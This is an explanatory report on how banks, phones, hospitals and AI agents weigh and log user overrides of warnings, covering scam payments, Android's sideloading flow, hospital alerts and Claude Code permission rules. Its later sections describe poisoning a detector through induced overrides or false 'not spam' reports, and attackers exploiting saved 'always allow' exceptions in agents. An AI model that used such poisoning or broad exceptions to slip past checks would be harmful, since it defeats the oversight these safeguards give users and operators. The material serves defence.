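Suppose the bank in the earlier example asks for a previous invoice instead of a general explanation. It finds a genuine match for 40% of honest customers and 2% of scam victims. A match lowers the chance of a scam from 10% to about 0.6%, whereas a fluent answer raised it. Finding no match is much weaker evidence, as with missing change tickets, and raises the chance only to about 15%.

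Some honest customers, such as someone paying a new builder for the first time, will have nothing to show. More questions are unlikely to help them, so the bank must allow the payment, delay it or refuse it on other evidence.

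## When should a system delay, escalate or refuse an override?

Some overrides still look doubtful after a system has checked every record it can. Short of refusing them, the system can show a more specific warning, ask whether someone is coaching the person, make the person wait, or bring in somebody else. Each step is more intrusive than the one before it, including for people who were right to override.

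### Warnings that name the danger

The mildest response is a better warning. Modic and Anderson's *Reading this may harm your computer* (2014) tested whether browsers could use scammers' techniques to make people heed malware warnings. It compared an appeal to authority, an appeal to what other people do, a concrete threat and a vague one.

Warnings that described a concrete threat worked best. According to Anderson's summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, people ignored a warning that a page "might harm your computer" but paid attention to one that said the page would try to steal their bank and card details. Authority had some effect too. People who trusted their browser's maker avoided a page if the maker's security team had confirmed that it contained malware. Social cues didn't seem to work, which surprised the researchers.

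Threatpost's *Using Psychology To Create A Better Malware Warning* reports that most respondents heeded the warnings regardless of wording, which limits how much better wording can help. The warnings were about web pages, and no caller was explaining them away, so the results may not carry over to someone who is being coached.

A bank's scam warning should probably describe something the customer can compare with the call she is on. "This payment may be a scam" is too vague for that, but "If someone from our fraud team told you to make this payment, that person is a criminal" is specific enough. A coached customer may have misstated what the payment is for, so the bank could warn about something many scams share, such as a caller who tells the customer to lie to the bank.

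### Android's "advanced flow"

Google combined several stronger measures in a process it calls the advanced flow, which Android users must complete before installing apps from developers who have not registered with the company. In Forsythe (2026), *Android developer verification*, the Google manager responsible for Android app safety explains what each step is for.

| Step | Pressure it should break |
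|---|---|
| Turn on developer mode in the settings | A scammer getting the victim to bypass protection with one tap |
| Confirm that nobody is coaching you | Someone talking the victim into switching off protection |
| Restart the phone and unlock it | A scammer listening on a call or watching through remote access |
| Wait one day | False urgency, such as threats of arrest or financial ruin |
| Confirm with a fingerprint, face or PIN | Someone other than the owner completing the change |

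The user can then allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely. Each installation still brings up a warning, but the user can tap "Install anyway".

When a system asks whether someone told the user to change the setting, it should act on a "yes" and mostly disregard a "no", because a coach can tell the victim to answer no. Suppose 20% of victims and 1% of honest users answer yes. A "yes" would then multiply the odds of a scam by 20, while a "no" would reduce them by only about a fifth.

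The screen may do more good as a concrete warning. *Take a look* (Simons, 2026) describes screenshots of the question from one of the first users to receive it. According to the text, scammers often tell victims to install apps this way, but government employees and genuine company representatives never ask people to. A victim can apply that rule to the caller even if she has already decided to answer no.

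Restarting the phone ends the call, but the scammer can ring back during the day-long wait because the phone still works normally. The victim can also use that time to ring her bank or mention the call to a friend. The wait is less of an obstacle to a fake investment "mentor", who can say that the trading app will be ready tomorrow.

The wait also happens only once. Someone who allows unregistered apps indefinitely to install a harmless game will have no delay to protect them if a scammer calls the following year. The seven-day option is safer, although a person who often installs such apps would have to repeat the wait.

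Another gap is ADB, a tool programmers use to install apps by typing commands, usually from a computer. It remains exempt, according to Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android's controversial new sideloading flow* (2026). Scammers already persuade people to paste harmful commands into their computers, so some may try this route, though victims would have to do much more than tap a screen.

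### The rollout and the campaign against it

Google began releasing the advanced flow in August 2026. On 30 September, it started enforcing developer registration at participating app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that enforcement will begin in all other countries in January 2027, starting with seven distributors and extending to every app source over several months.

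Google says that registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs. If that is right, very few installs will involve the wait. Google has published no results on how many scams the wait prevents. Scammers could avoid it by registering, buying a registered developer's account, or persuading victims to install a genuine remote-control app.

Many enthusiasts dislike the change. When Android Authority polled its readers after the March announcement, 79% of more than 7,300 respondents thought it hurt Android's openness or was overkill. People who read a website about Android are more likely than most to install unregistered apps, so the poll overrepresents those the change affects most.

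The organised opposition objects to much more than the one-day wait. Keep Android Open's *Your phone is about to stop being yours* lists 71 organisations that have signed an open letter against the policy, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the European Consumer Organisation. The campaign argues that people bought their phones on the understanding that they could install what they liked, and that Google is now changing those terms on hardware they own. It also argues that checking a developer's identity does not make their code safe, and that criminals will register while dissidents and volunteers cannot or will not. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026) adds that collecting developers' legal names could endanger them.

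The campaign wrongly predicted that there would be no way to opt out. The advanced flow exists, and ADB still works. Google has also created free accounts for students and hobbyists, who can share an app with up to 50 devices without showing identification.

But the objection about control still stands. Google delivers the flow through Google Play Services, which it updates separately from the operating system. *Google Unveils Its "Advanced Flow" for Unverified Third-Party App Installation* quotes the team behind F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, as pointing out that Google could therefore restrict or remove the flow at any time without the user's consent. For example, Google could extend the one-day wait to a week.

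Google could impose a wait without registering anyone by applying it to every app from outside the official stores. That would answer the objection about identity but delay many more honest users. The register limits the wait to fewer than 1% of installs.

### A second person

A delay helps only if the victim uses it to think again or talk to someone, and a frightened victim may do neither. The system can instead arrange a conversation, for example by having bank staff call the customer. Whoever speaks to the victim needs evidence that the attacker did not supply, as the Chase customer's trip to her branch showed. They also need the authority to stop the payment and enough time to investigate it.

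Calling every flagged customer would take too much staff time. The detector in this report's first example flagged 10,098 payments in a million, of which 99 were fraudulent. A ten-minute call about each one would take 1,683 hours, or 17 hours for every fraud. If staff called only the 140 customers who were sharing their screens during a call with an unsaved number, they would need about 23 hours to reach 40 victims, or 35 minutes for each. A bank should therefore narrow down the group using signals that take less time to check before staff call anyone. Otherwise staff will rush the calls, as overworked analysts rush through alerts.

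### A hard stop that worked too well

A hard stop is a flag that a user cannot override alone. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes what happened when two Philadelphia hospitals tried a flag that was nearly this strict.

The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. When a clinician ordered one of these drugs for a patient already taking the other, the computer blocked the order. The clinician could override the block by calling a pharmacist, or by recording that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

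In a trial that began in August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians to receive either the alert or the hospitals' usual safeguard, a phone call from a pharmacist about the risk. Clinicians with the alert dropped the order after 57% of 194 alerts, meaning that they did not place it again within ten minutes. The other group dropped 13.5% of the 148 orders that would have triggered the alert. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though a gap remained at the end.

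The researchers also checked for harm every month and found four patients whose treatment had suffered. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive measure. Two patients went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The hospitals' ethics board ended the trial early. The board had earlier doubted whether the trial was ethical, because it was so sure the alert would work that it worried about withholding it from some clinicians.

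None of the four patients came to harm from the delays, according to Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals. But the alert had appeared for only 52 patients, so it disrupted the treatment of about 1 in 13. Clinicians with the alert dropped about 85 more orders than they would have at the other group's rate, so roughly one treatment was delayed or missed for every 21 extra orders the alert stopped.

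Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether this tradeoff was worthwhile. The trial measured what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled. It counted an order as a success if the doctor dropped it within ten minutes, even though the doctor may have forgotten a treatment rather than averted a danger.

Clinicians in the trial could always ring the pharmacist to get past the hard stop, yet four patients still missed treatment. The alert's wording may have contributed, because it presented the phone call as an option only for urgent antibiotics. Doctors trying to prescribe warfarin were told to stop the antibiotic instead, and two of the four cases involved warfarin. A hard stop needs a route for every kind of urgent case. Someone should also follow up abandoned orders, because a patient may not know that the doctor meant to prescribe anything and so may not complain, as a bank customer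 usually would when a payment fails.

### Refusal by law in Singapore

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025, which took effect that July, lets police order banks to restrict the accounts of someone they believe is about to pay a scammer. The government intended these restriction orders as a last resort for people who still insist there is no scam after police, bank staff or relatives have tried to convince them. An order lasts for up to 30 days, and police can extend it five times, for a total of about six months.

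Police have rarely used the power to issue restriction orders. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reports that police had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026. Nine were still in force, two had reached the limit of five extensions, and police had lifted one because they judged the person was no longer at risk of paying the scammer.

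Police issued twelve orders in seven and a half months, roughly one for every 1,500 scams in which victims sent the money themselves, judging by the police's half-yearly totals. Most victims report a scam only after they have paid, when an order would be too late, so the low number doesn't show that police are reluctant to use the power.

The orders that ended are more revealing, although there were only three. Two ended because the law required it after about six months, not because the police thought the danger had passed. The ministry did not report how much money the orders had saved or whether those two people later paid.

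The orders also restrict ordinary spending. Anyone under one must apply to the police to withdraw or transfer money, and 10 of the 12 people did so for daily expenses. The police approved these requests and say they handle them quickly. A member of parliament asked whether banks could set transaction limits or let regular bills go through instead. The minister replied that this would require significant changes to the banks' systems and that the government had decided not to prioritise it.

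Parliament amended the Act in September 2026. The new law passed unanimously, according to AsiaOne's *Bank account holders restricted for suspected scam mule activities not prevented from* (2026). It is mostly about mules, the people whose accounts scammers use to move money. For victims under restriction orders, the main change in the Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) is an administrative requirement that banks give police the contact details of everyone the banks must legally notify.

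The bill's powers over suspected mules go much further. Police can restrict a person's use of a service, such as a bank account or phone line, for up to three years if they suspect the person will use it for a scam. They can also order a bank to disable an account for up to 30 days, and can extend this once. The order doesn't have to name an account. It can set conditions, such as a certain number of transactions within a certain period, and require the bank to disable every account that meets them, which is in effect an automated flag that the customer can't override.

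In CNA's *Gho Sze Kee on Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026), the member of parliament warned that suspicion alone could now trigger serious consequences. CNA's *Anti-scam efforts* (2026) reports that others worried about innocent people with frozen accounts, and that the government promised a fair and swift review. Manipulated people may need that review too, because scammers sometimes persuade their victims to pass on other people's money.

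### Delay and repayment in Britain

Britain lets the bank decide whether to delay a suspicious payment. Banks normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let them hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the customer into paying, and must need the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. It must explain the delay to the customer unless the law forbids this, and cover any interest or charges the delay causes.

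Four days is enough time for a frightened customer to calm down and for a bank to call a builder on an old phone number. Some victims will need much longer, since even six months apparently wasn't enough for two people in Singapore.

The greater difference is who pays when the scam succeeds. Under rules that the Payment Systems Regulator also introduced in October 2024, British banks must reimburse most individuals tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, and the customer may have to pay the first £100. The rules don't cover international payments, so they would not have helped Mrs Philipp, whose £700,000 went to the United Arab Emirates.

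A customer who ignores a warning usually keeps this protection. The bank can refuse to reimburse them only by proving that they were grossly negligent, a much higher standard than ordinary carelessness. It cannot use this exception if the customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The regulator also advises banks not to rely on standard wording that customers see on most payments. Banks therefore have a financial reason to write the concrete warnings that Modic and Anderson recommend.

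Singapore's official framework for sharing scam losses, by contrast, covers certain phishing scams but not payments that victims authorise themselves. If the police do not stop such a payment, the victim usually bears the loss.

Who bears the loss affects how readily a bank will refuse an override. Suppose a scam would cost £10,000, and wrongly refusing an honest payment would do £200 of harm, £20 to the bank and £180 to the customer. Counting everyone's costs, the bank should refuse when the chance of a scam is above about 2%. But if it counts only its own costs, it will use a different threshold.

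| Who bears the £10,000 | Bank's own cost if the scam succeeds | Chance of a scam above which the bank refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | £50 for handling the complaint | 29% |
| The two banks equally | £5,000 | 0.4% |

When customers bear the losses from scams, banks let too many through. Making banks share the losses gives them a reason to stop scams, but also to refuse too many honest payments, because customers bear most of the harm from a wrongful refusal. Reimbursement therefore works best with some penalty for wrongful refusals, such as compensation for a customer who loses a house purchase as a result.

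If customers could go ahead with a flagged payment by giving up their right to reimbursement, an honest customer could insist on a payment without putting the bank's money at risk, but a coached victim would sign away that right as readily as she confirmed the payment. She would then lose her savings and have no right to reimbursement.

### Whose choice is it?

The main objection to delaying or refusing overrides is that the money and the phone belong to the person using them. Adults are free to lend to unreliable relatives, invest in businesses that will probably fail and send presents to people they have met only online. A bank has no general right to veto a decision because it looks foolish, though it may be unable to tell a foolish decision from a scam.

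Insisting that there is no scam doesn't help the customer, because victims insist on it just as firmly as people who aren't being scammed. If the police or the bank treat her insistence as evidence that she is being manipulated, nothing she says can clear her. An AI agent that ignores anyone it considers manipulated creates the same problem, but in the customer's case the state may be enforcing the judgement.

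The mistakes can also do the most harm to people who are already in danger. A woman leaving a violent partner, for example, might hurriedly move her savings to an account she has never used and refuse to explain why, while on the phone with an adviser from a women's refuge. Each of these details suggests coaching. A four-day delay could leave the money where her partner can take it, and a well-meant call to a relative could reveal her plan.

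The usual reply is that a coerced or deceived choice is not really the person's own. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gives the classic example of a man about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill argues that someone may pull him back without infringing his liberty, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. Similarly, a victim who moves her savings to a scammer's "safe account" wants to keep them safe, so stopping the payment does what she wants. If the scammer has threatened her with arrest, he has already taken away much of her freedom, and the bank restores some of it by stopping the payment.

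This is a good argument when the bank knows there is a scam, but usually it has only a probability. If it stops every payment with a 10% chance of being a scam, it interferes with nine people's free choices for every victim it protects. Mill himself says that when the danger is only possible, we should warn the person rather than stop them. He makes an exception for children and for people who are delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think clearly.

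That exception fits a customer with a threatening caller on the line, and it justifies making her wait until she has calmed down and can speak to someone else. It fits less well for a man who has believed in an investment for months. He is calm, and he still disagrees with the police after listening to them explain why they think it is a fraud.

A scam victim's false belief may mean that he doesn't really want what he is choosing, but people buy overpriced shares because of false beliefs every day, and few would let a bank stop them. In a scam, somebody planted the belief in order to steal the money. That is a good reason to punish the scammer but a weaker reason to control the victim, whose reasoning may be no worse than a share buyer's.

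The reply also only justifies stopping choices that the scammer has influenced. People under Singapore's orders had to ask the police for grocery money, even though nobody had deceived them about needing groceries. A limit on transfers to new payees would fit the reply much better than a restriction on the whole account.

A delay can therefore be defended in terms of the person's own freedom, but a refusal that lasts for months depends mostly on a judgement about their welfare. That judgement may still be right, because someone who loses their life savings will have far fewer choices afterwards. But such a refusal is still paternalistic, so someone other than the bank should make the decision, the refusal should expire, and the person should be able to appeal without having to admit they were deceived.

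The objection has much less force when people are deciding for others. A doctor who overrides an alert risks a patient's health, and a security analyst risks an employer's network. Their right to run their own lives doesn't give them grounds to resist a hard stop, though they may have other good reasons, such as having information the software lacks.

### Matching the response to the case

The choice between delaying, escalating and refusing an override depends on whether the action can wait, whether anyone can undo it, and who would bear the loss. Whether the system should intervene at all still depends on the estimated danger and the possible harms of intervening and of not intervening.

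| Situation | Suitable response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can easily undo the harm | Warn, allow the action and keep a way to reverse it | An AI agent edits files that have a backup |
| The harm is permanent and waiting costs little | Delay, and use the time to check independent records | A first large payment to an investment firm |
| The harm is permanent and waiting is dangerous | Involve a second person who can decide within minutes | An urgent antibiotic for a patient on warfarin |
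| The loss would fall on someone else | Require approval from a person who answers for that loss | An employee sends out the payroll file |
| Strong independent evidence of a scam, and the person persists after a delay | Refuse for a limited time, with an appeal | A victim who wants to send more money to a known scammer |

Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on how the system is designed. If a receiving bank held large first payments for a day before releasing them, the sending bank could accept more overrides, because it could still get the money back. An AI agent that moves files to a recycling folder needs permission less often than one that deletes them permanently.

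Refusing an override is also easier to justify if the user has another way to take the action. In Claude Code's auto mode, certain actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders, stay blocked even if the user approves them. A user who needs to take such an action can leave the mode and take direct responsibility for it. Android's exemption for ADB is similar. These exits are reasonable when users mostly risk their own property, but an employee should not be able to leave a protective mode to send out customers' data.

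The hardest cases are both urgent and irreversible. A house buyer may lose the property if her deposit doesn't arrive by noon. Criminals target such payments because they are large and the buyer is in a hurry, and she may not get the money back if it goes to the wrong account. Someone at the bank should ring her solicitor immediately, using a number the bank has looked up itself.

Attackers will claim urgency whenever it gets them easier treatment, so an urgent request should reach a human sooner but not skip the check. The system can also look for evidence of the urgency. A hospital can see from a patient's record that an infection is getting worse, and a solicitor can confirm a completion date. If a bank customer's only evidence of a deadline is what a caller has told her, the bank has more reason to make her wait.

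## What can override logs reveal, and is it safe to learn from them?

When a customer insists on a payment, her bank has to decide with the evidence it has that day. Later it may learn whether she was right. If it kept a good record of the override, it can compare her case with thousands of others and find faulty flags or attacks that no single case would reveal.

### What a useful entry contains

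Many systems record only that the user approved the action, whether the override was informed or induced. Such a record would be the same for the two customers who each confirmed a £21,000 payment for building work, even though a caller had coached one of them. A fuller log might contain these entries.

| Part of the entry | Customer with a builder | Coached customer |
|---|---|---|
| Flag and its stated reason | Large first payment to a new account | Large first payment to a new account |
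| What the screen showed | Full text of the scam warning | Full text of the scam warning |
| Response | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Justification | "Building work" | "Building work" |
| Circumstances | No call in progress | On a call with an unsaved number |
| What prompted the payment | A quote the builder sent three weeks earlier | Nothing older than the call |
| Later outcome | Builder confirmed receipt | Customer reported a scam two days later |

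The first four rows are identical. The outcome row comes too late to help the coached customer, but it is the most useful one for protecting others because it shows whether the override was right.

The log should keep the exact text shown to the user, because without it an auditor can't judge whether the warning named the danger. This matters even more with AI agents, because the user may have approved an inaccurate description of the action. Neither the agent nor the person who approved the action should be able to edit the entry.

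### Breaking the glass

Hospitals have long relied on logs to control one kind of override. Many record systems restrict who can open a patient's file but let staff "break the glass" in an emergency. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026), the clinician must usually justify the access, the system logs it automatically, and someone reviews it afterwards. Many flagging systems also allow the override first and check it later, although the hospital restriction, unlike a flag, isn't a warning about a suspicious act.

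The later check fails if staff break the glass too often. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital where staff used such access too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. The log was so large, and so many of the recorded reasons were uninformative, that nobody could feasibly audit it for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites Norwegian research in which about 45% of users had authorised themselves this way, opening roughly half of 100,000 patient records.

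The few informative reasons in the log still showed what kinds of access the staff regularly needed, which the hospital could then provide without an override.

Australia has a national version of the same arrangement. Patients can lock their My Health Record with a code, and healthcare staff can override the lock if there is a serious threat to someone's health or safety. The national audit office (ANAO) reported in 2019 that monthly use of the override had risen from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. Only 8.2% of the uses opened a record that had extra access controls, so most involved no lock at all. The agency that runs the system asked for a written explanation of every use. Some providers never replied and some replies suggested a breach of the law, but the agency had not referred any of these cases to the privacy regulator.

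That regulator, the OAIC, published its own assessment in 2024. Staff had used the override 6,557 times in 2022. The regulator surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies that had used it at least once that year, according to the central log. Of the 222 that answered whether they had used it, 145 (65%) said they had not. Only 28% of respondents said they recorded each use, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Among those that kept their own records, all but one seemed to have missed some uses.

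The central log was more complete because it was filled in automatically. But it records only who opened which file and when, not why. The OAIC therefore recommends that staff also write down what the threat was and why they could not get the patient's consent, and that someone check these notes against the log.

### The Vanderbilt medicine cabinet

An accurate log is little help if overrides are so routine that a dangerous one looks like the rest. On 26 December 2017, a doctor ordered the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville who was anxious about a scan. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, took vecuronium from an electronic medicine cabinet instead. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those that control breathing. Murphey died the next day.

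The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), the federal inspection report, sets out the timeline. The hospital's system received the order for Versed at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist verified it two minutes later. Vaught said she could not find the drug under the patient's name, so she switched the cabinet to override mode, which gives access to drugs that no pharmacist has checked for that patient. She typed "VE" and chose the first result, which was vecuronium because the cabinet searched generic names by default and Versed's generic name is midazolam. A red box stated that overrides were for urgent orders. The cabinet released the drug at 2:59, and staff called the emergency team at 3:29.

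According to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*, Vaught told the state nursing board that overriding was "something we did as part of our practice every day", even to get a bag of fluids. She said the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around delays caused by new records software. A former Vanderbilt nurse, testifying for the prosecution, confirmed the delays and said nurses could use overrides to avoid them. Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied that the practice was widespread.

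WHYY's *Tennessee nurse convicted in lethal drug error sentenced to 3 years probation* reports that prosecutors argued Vaught had circumvented safeguards by using override mode. In March 2022, a jury convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect. Advisory Board (2022) reports that many nurses and medical experts praised the sentence of probation.

The override was only one of the errors. Vaught also did not read the name on the vial, which had a red cap warning of a paralysing agent, and she left Murphey unmonitored after the injection. If nurses really did use overrides every day for ordinary supplies, this one would not have stood out in a list of overrides. A fuller entry would have shown a paralysing drug going to a patient with no order for it, ten minutes after a pharmacist had approved a sedative for her. Software could check for that combination before it opens the drawer.

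The hospital already classed vecuronium as a high-alert drug, but PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* notes that the hospital had no specific precautions against removing such drugs by override. After the death, the hospital took vecuronium off the override list but kept a similar drug, rocuronium, because emergency teams may need it immediately.

*Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (2025), a review of research on these cabinets, describes a proposal to link each override to a medical reason so that administrators can learn why nurses bypass the pharmacist and fix the cause. At Vanderbilt, clearly recorded reasons might have alerted administrators to the delays, or to the trouble with searching for brand names, before anyone died.

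### Finding faulty alerts

Override logs are most useful when someone reviews many overrides of the same flag. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, did this with about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff, excluding drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts.

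1. Count how often staff dismissed each alert without acting on it over six months, and rank the alerts.
2. Plot each leading alert over time and look for sudden changes, where its frequency at least doubles or halves.
3. Break the figures down by hospital, department and job.
4. Show the results to a panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff, and ask why the alert exists and why people dismiss it.
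5. If the panel can't explain an alert, interview the people who see it and the people who maintain it.

Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest. The worst of these prompted doctors to check which medicines a patient took at home. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff took no action 99% of the time. The panel found that it went off when a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished their part.

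Three of the 11 had risen sharply. One, which warned that an infected patient lacked the right isolation precautions, jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site. Its programming had no errors and had not changed. But the clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and the site had complex patients and many new nurses. The designers had meant the alert for infection-control administrators, and the nurses who now received it thought it was outside their job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert silently to the administrators instead.

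A dashboard of override rates would have shown the jump but not the reason, which took interviews to find. The study also didn't examine what happened to patients after the overrides, so a high rate shows that an alert isn't changing what staff do, not that the danger is imaginary. Nurses overrode an alert about suicidal thoughts 98% of the time, and the panel complained that it relied on a patient's list of past problems, such as depression, instead of the reason for admission. That is a reason to rebuild the alert, but it would be reckless to switch it off because of the override rate alone.

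### Finding one attack behind many overrides

Combining overrides can expose an attacker too. Suppose a bank flags a payment to a new account and puts the chance that the account belongs to a scammer at 10%. It then finds that five unrelated customers have overridden flags on payments to that account within a week. If this happens with 10% of scammers' accounts but only 0.1% of honest ones, the cluster multiplies the odds by 100:

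1/9 × 100 = 100/9

The chance that the account belongs to a scammer is now about 92%, although each override looked ordinary on its own. The bank can also look for clusters of overrides that share a phone number, a web address, a file or the wording of a justification. Scammers reuse their scripts, so five customers who type the same unusual explanation deserve a closer look, though not if they all just picked "building work" from a menu.

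A faulty alert and an attack can both produce a sudden burst of overrides of one flag. The 3CX customers saw one program flagged on many companies' computers and concluded that the security software was broken. A team using the Mayo Clinic's method might have concluded the same from that data.

A burst of overrides caused by a faulty alert should involve many unrelated payees or files, and it usually follows a change in the organisation's own systems or rules, as it did with the isolation alert. A burst caused by an attack is more likely to centre on something an outsider controls, such as one bank account or one supplier's update. Neither pattern is conclusive, so the organisation should investigate any burst and keep the flag on until it finds the cause.

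### Which overrides to review

Reviewing every override is rarely possible. A simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* found that a large hospital could not feasibly audit all its access overrides, and checking even a few per cent would be a very large job. A simple rule can make better use of reviewers' time.

1. Review every override that could cause a large or irreversible loss.
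2. Review a random share of the rest.
3. Let software search all of them for clusters.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 overrides a month, 200 of them on payments above £10,000. It reviews those 200 and a random 3% (294) of the other 9,800. At ten minutes each, the 494 reviews take about 82 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for all 10,000.

The random part lets the bank estimate how common scams are among the cases it has not checked. If reviewers find six scams among the 294 (2%), there are probably about 200 among the 9,800, though the number could plausibly be from about 75 to 430. Random selection also means scammers can't be sure of avoiding review by keeping each payment at £9,900.

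A 3% sample is poor at catching small campaigns. The chance that it includes at least one of n overrides is

1 − 0.97ⁿ

which is 26% for a campaign of 10 overrides and 95% for one of 100. The search for clusters is therefore needed for the small ones. The bank should also add up linked payments before applying the £10,000 limit, because a scammer can split a large theft into several small ones.

### How overrides can train a detector to ignore an attack

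So far, people have used the log to decide what to investigate. If the detector is instead retrained automatically, with each override treated as a correction, an attacker who can induce overrides can corrupt it. Retraining this way is still appealing because overrides are plentiful and require no extra labeling work, and most of them are right.

1. The detector flags a scam payment.
2. The scammer persuades the victim to override the flag.
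3. The system labels the payment a false alarm.
4. The next version of the detector learns from this label and gives similar payments a lower risk score.
5. After enough such labels, the detector stops flagging these payments, and later victims get no warning at all.

The last step also hides the damage, because without flags there are no overrides to review, and the bank may see the fall in "false alarms" as an improvement.

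Suppose 100 flagged payments share a pattern, and 80 of them are scams. If 78 of the 80 victims and 18 of the 20 honest customers override the flag, the system labels those 96 payments harmless. A detector trained on those labels would put the chance of a scam at 4%, when it is 80%. That is below the earlier threshold of 4.8%, so the bank would let all payments that fit the pattern through.

Email providers have faced this kind of attack for years. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a survey based on anti-abuse work at Google, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". They made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but Bursztein does not say whether any worked. Attackers may not need to control much of the data. Controlling 1% of the training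 messages was enough to make SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, useless.

The spammers made the false reports themselves. A coached bank customer is harder to filter out, because she may have made honest overrides for years.

False feedback can also cause a detector to flag innocent content. Bursztein describes people who report such content as abusive to harm a competitor or take revenge, and warns that attackers will eventually exploit any feedback mechanism. If a bank automatically blocked every payee that several customers had reported, a builder could block payments to a rival with a few false reports. Bursztein advises checking that feedback is authentic and combining it with other evidence, and never linking it directly to a penalty.

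### Safer labels and limits on influence

The best protection is to train the detector on what happened after the override. A payment is labelled a scam if an investigation confirms it, and harmless if there is good evidence for that, such as the builder confirming the request when the bank calls a previously known number. An override alone leaves the payment unlabelled. In the example of 100 payments, the 78 scams would no longer be labelled harmless, and most would get the right label once their victims came forward.

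Data on outcomes arrives later than data on overrides and is less complete. Investment scams can take years to come to light, and some victims are too ashamed to report them, so the lack of a report after a month is weak evidence that a payment was honest. The random reviews provide labels for cases that nobody has reported. They should also include some payments that the detector did not flag, because otherwise the bank can't discover that the detector has stopped flagging a real danger.

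A second protection is to limit how much any one user can contribute. Suppose a million honest users each send one "not spam" report, while a spammer uses 500 accounts to send 1,000 reports each. The spammer supplies a third of all the reports. If the provider counts at most five reports from each account, the spammer's share falls to about 0.25%.

Limits are useful even without an attacker, because a few people often produce most of the data. Cho and colleagues found that 40 of the 584 prescribers in the Boston kidney-alert study accounted for almost half of the alerts. Those 40 overrode 90.5% of their alerts, while the others averaged 70%. Software that learned from every override equally would mostly have learned the habits of those 40. But a limit doesn't help against a scammer who deceives 500 real customers once each, so the bank would still need confirmed outcomes and a search for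 clusters.

Bursztein recommends two further checks before a company deploys a retrained detector. The company can run it silently alongside the old one on the same traffic and investigate any large differences. It can also require the new detector to correctly classify a fixed set of known attacks and ordinary cases. An attacker who has poisoned the training data can't change that set, but the set offers no protection against kinds of attack it doesn't include.

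### When one override becomes a permanent rule

A system that lets people save exceptions can generalize wrongly from an override, even without machine learning. Clicking "always allow" turns one override into a rule for every similar future action, including actions the user would have refused.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had created such a rule, allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) to run without approval. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Five per cent of users had allowed every shell command. Another 43% had allowed any command that starts a general-purpose programming tool such as Python. This is nearly as broad, because the agent can write a Python program to delete files or send data elsewhere. Almost everyone who had made a rule had therefore given up most of the protection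 that approval prompts provide, perhaps to stop the agent from asking about a harmless script.

Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again as soon as the user leaves that mode. Wang and colleagues found the same problem across the agent products they surveyed. Each "always allow" widens what the agent can do, and none of the products had a principled way to narrow it again.

A saved exception also removes evidence, because later actions that match it raise no flag and leave no override in the log. If an attacker induced the original approval, or later takes control of the agent, the exception will let the attack through without anyone making a new decision. The system should therefore log every action that an exception allows, together with the override that created the exception.

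Exceptions should also be narrow and have an expiry date. An exception could cover one script instead of everything written in Python, and lapse if the script changes. If the 3CX customers' exceptions had lasted three days, those created on 22 March would have expired on the 25th, five days before 3CX confirmed the attack. Some customers would probably have renewed them, but others might have noticed that reports were still coming in.

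When rules expire often, users get more renewal prompts, and people soon approve prompts by habit. A rule that nobody has used for a month can lapse with little disruption, because the user may never need it again. The system could automatically renew a rule in daily use while it stays narrow and nothing it covers has changed, and ask the user only about rules that would let an attacker do serious damage.
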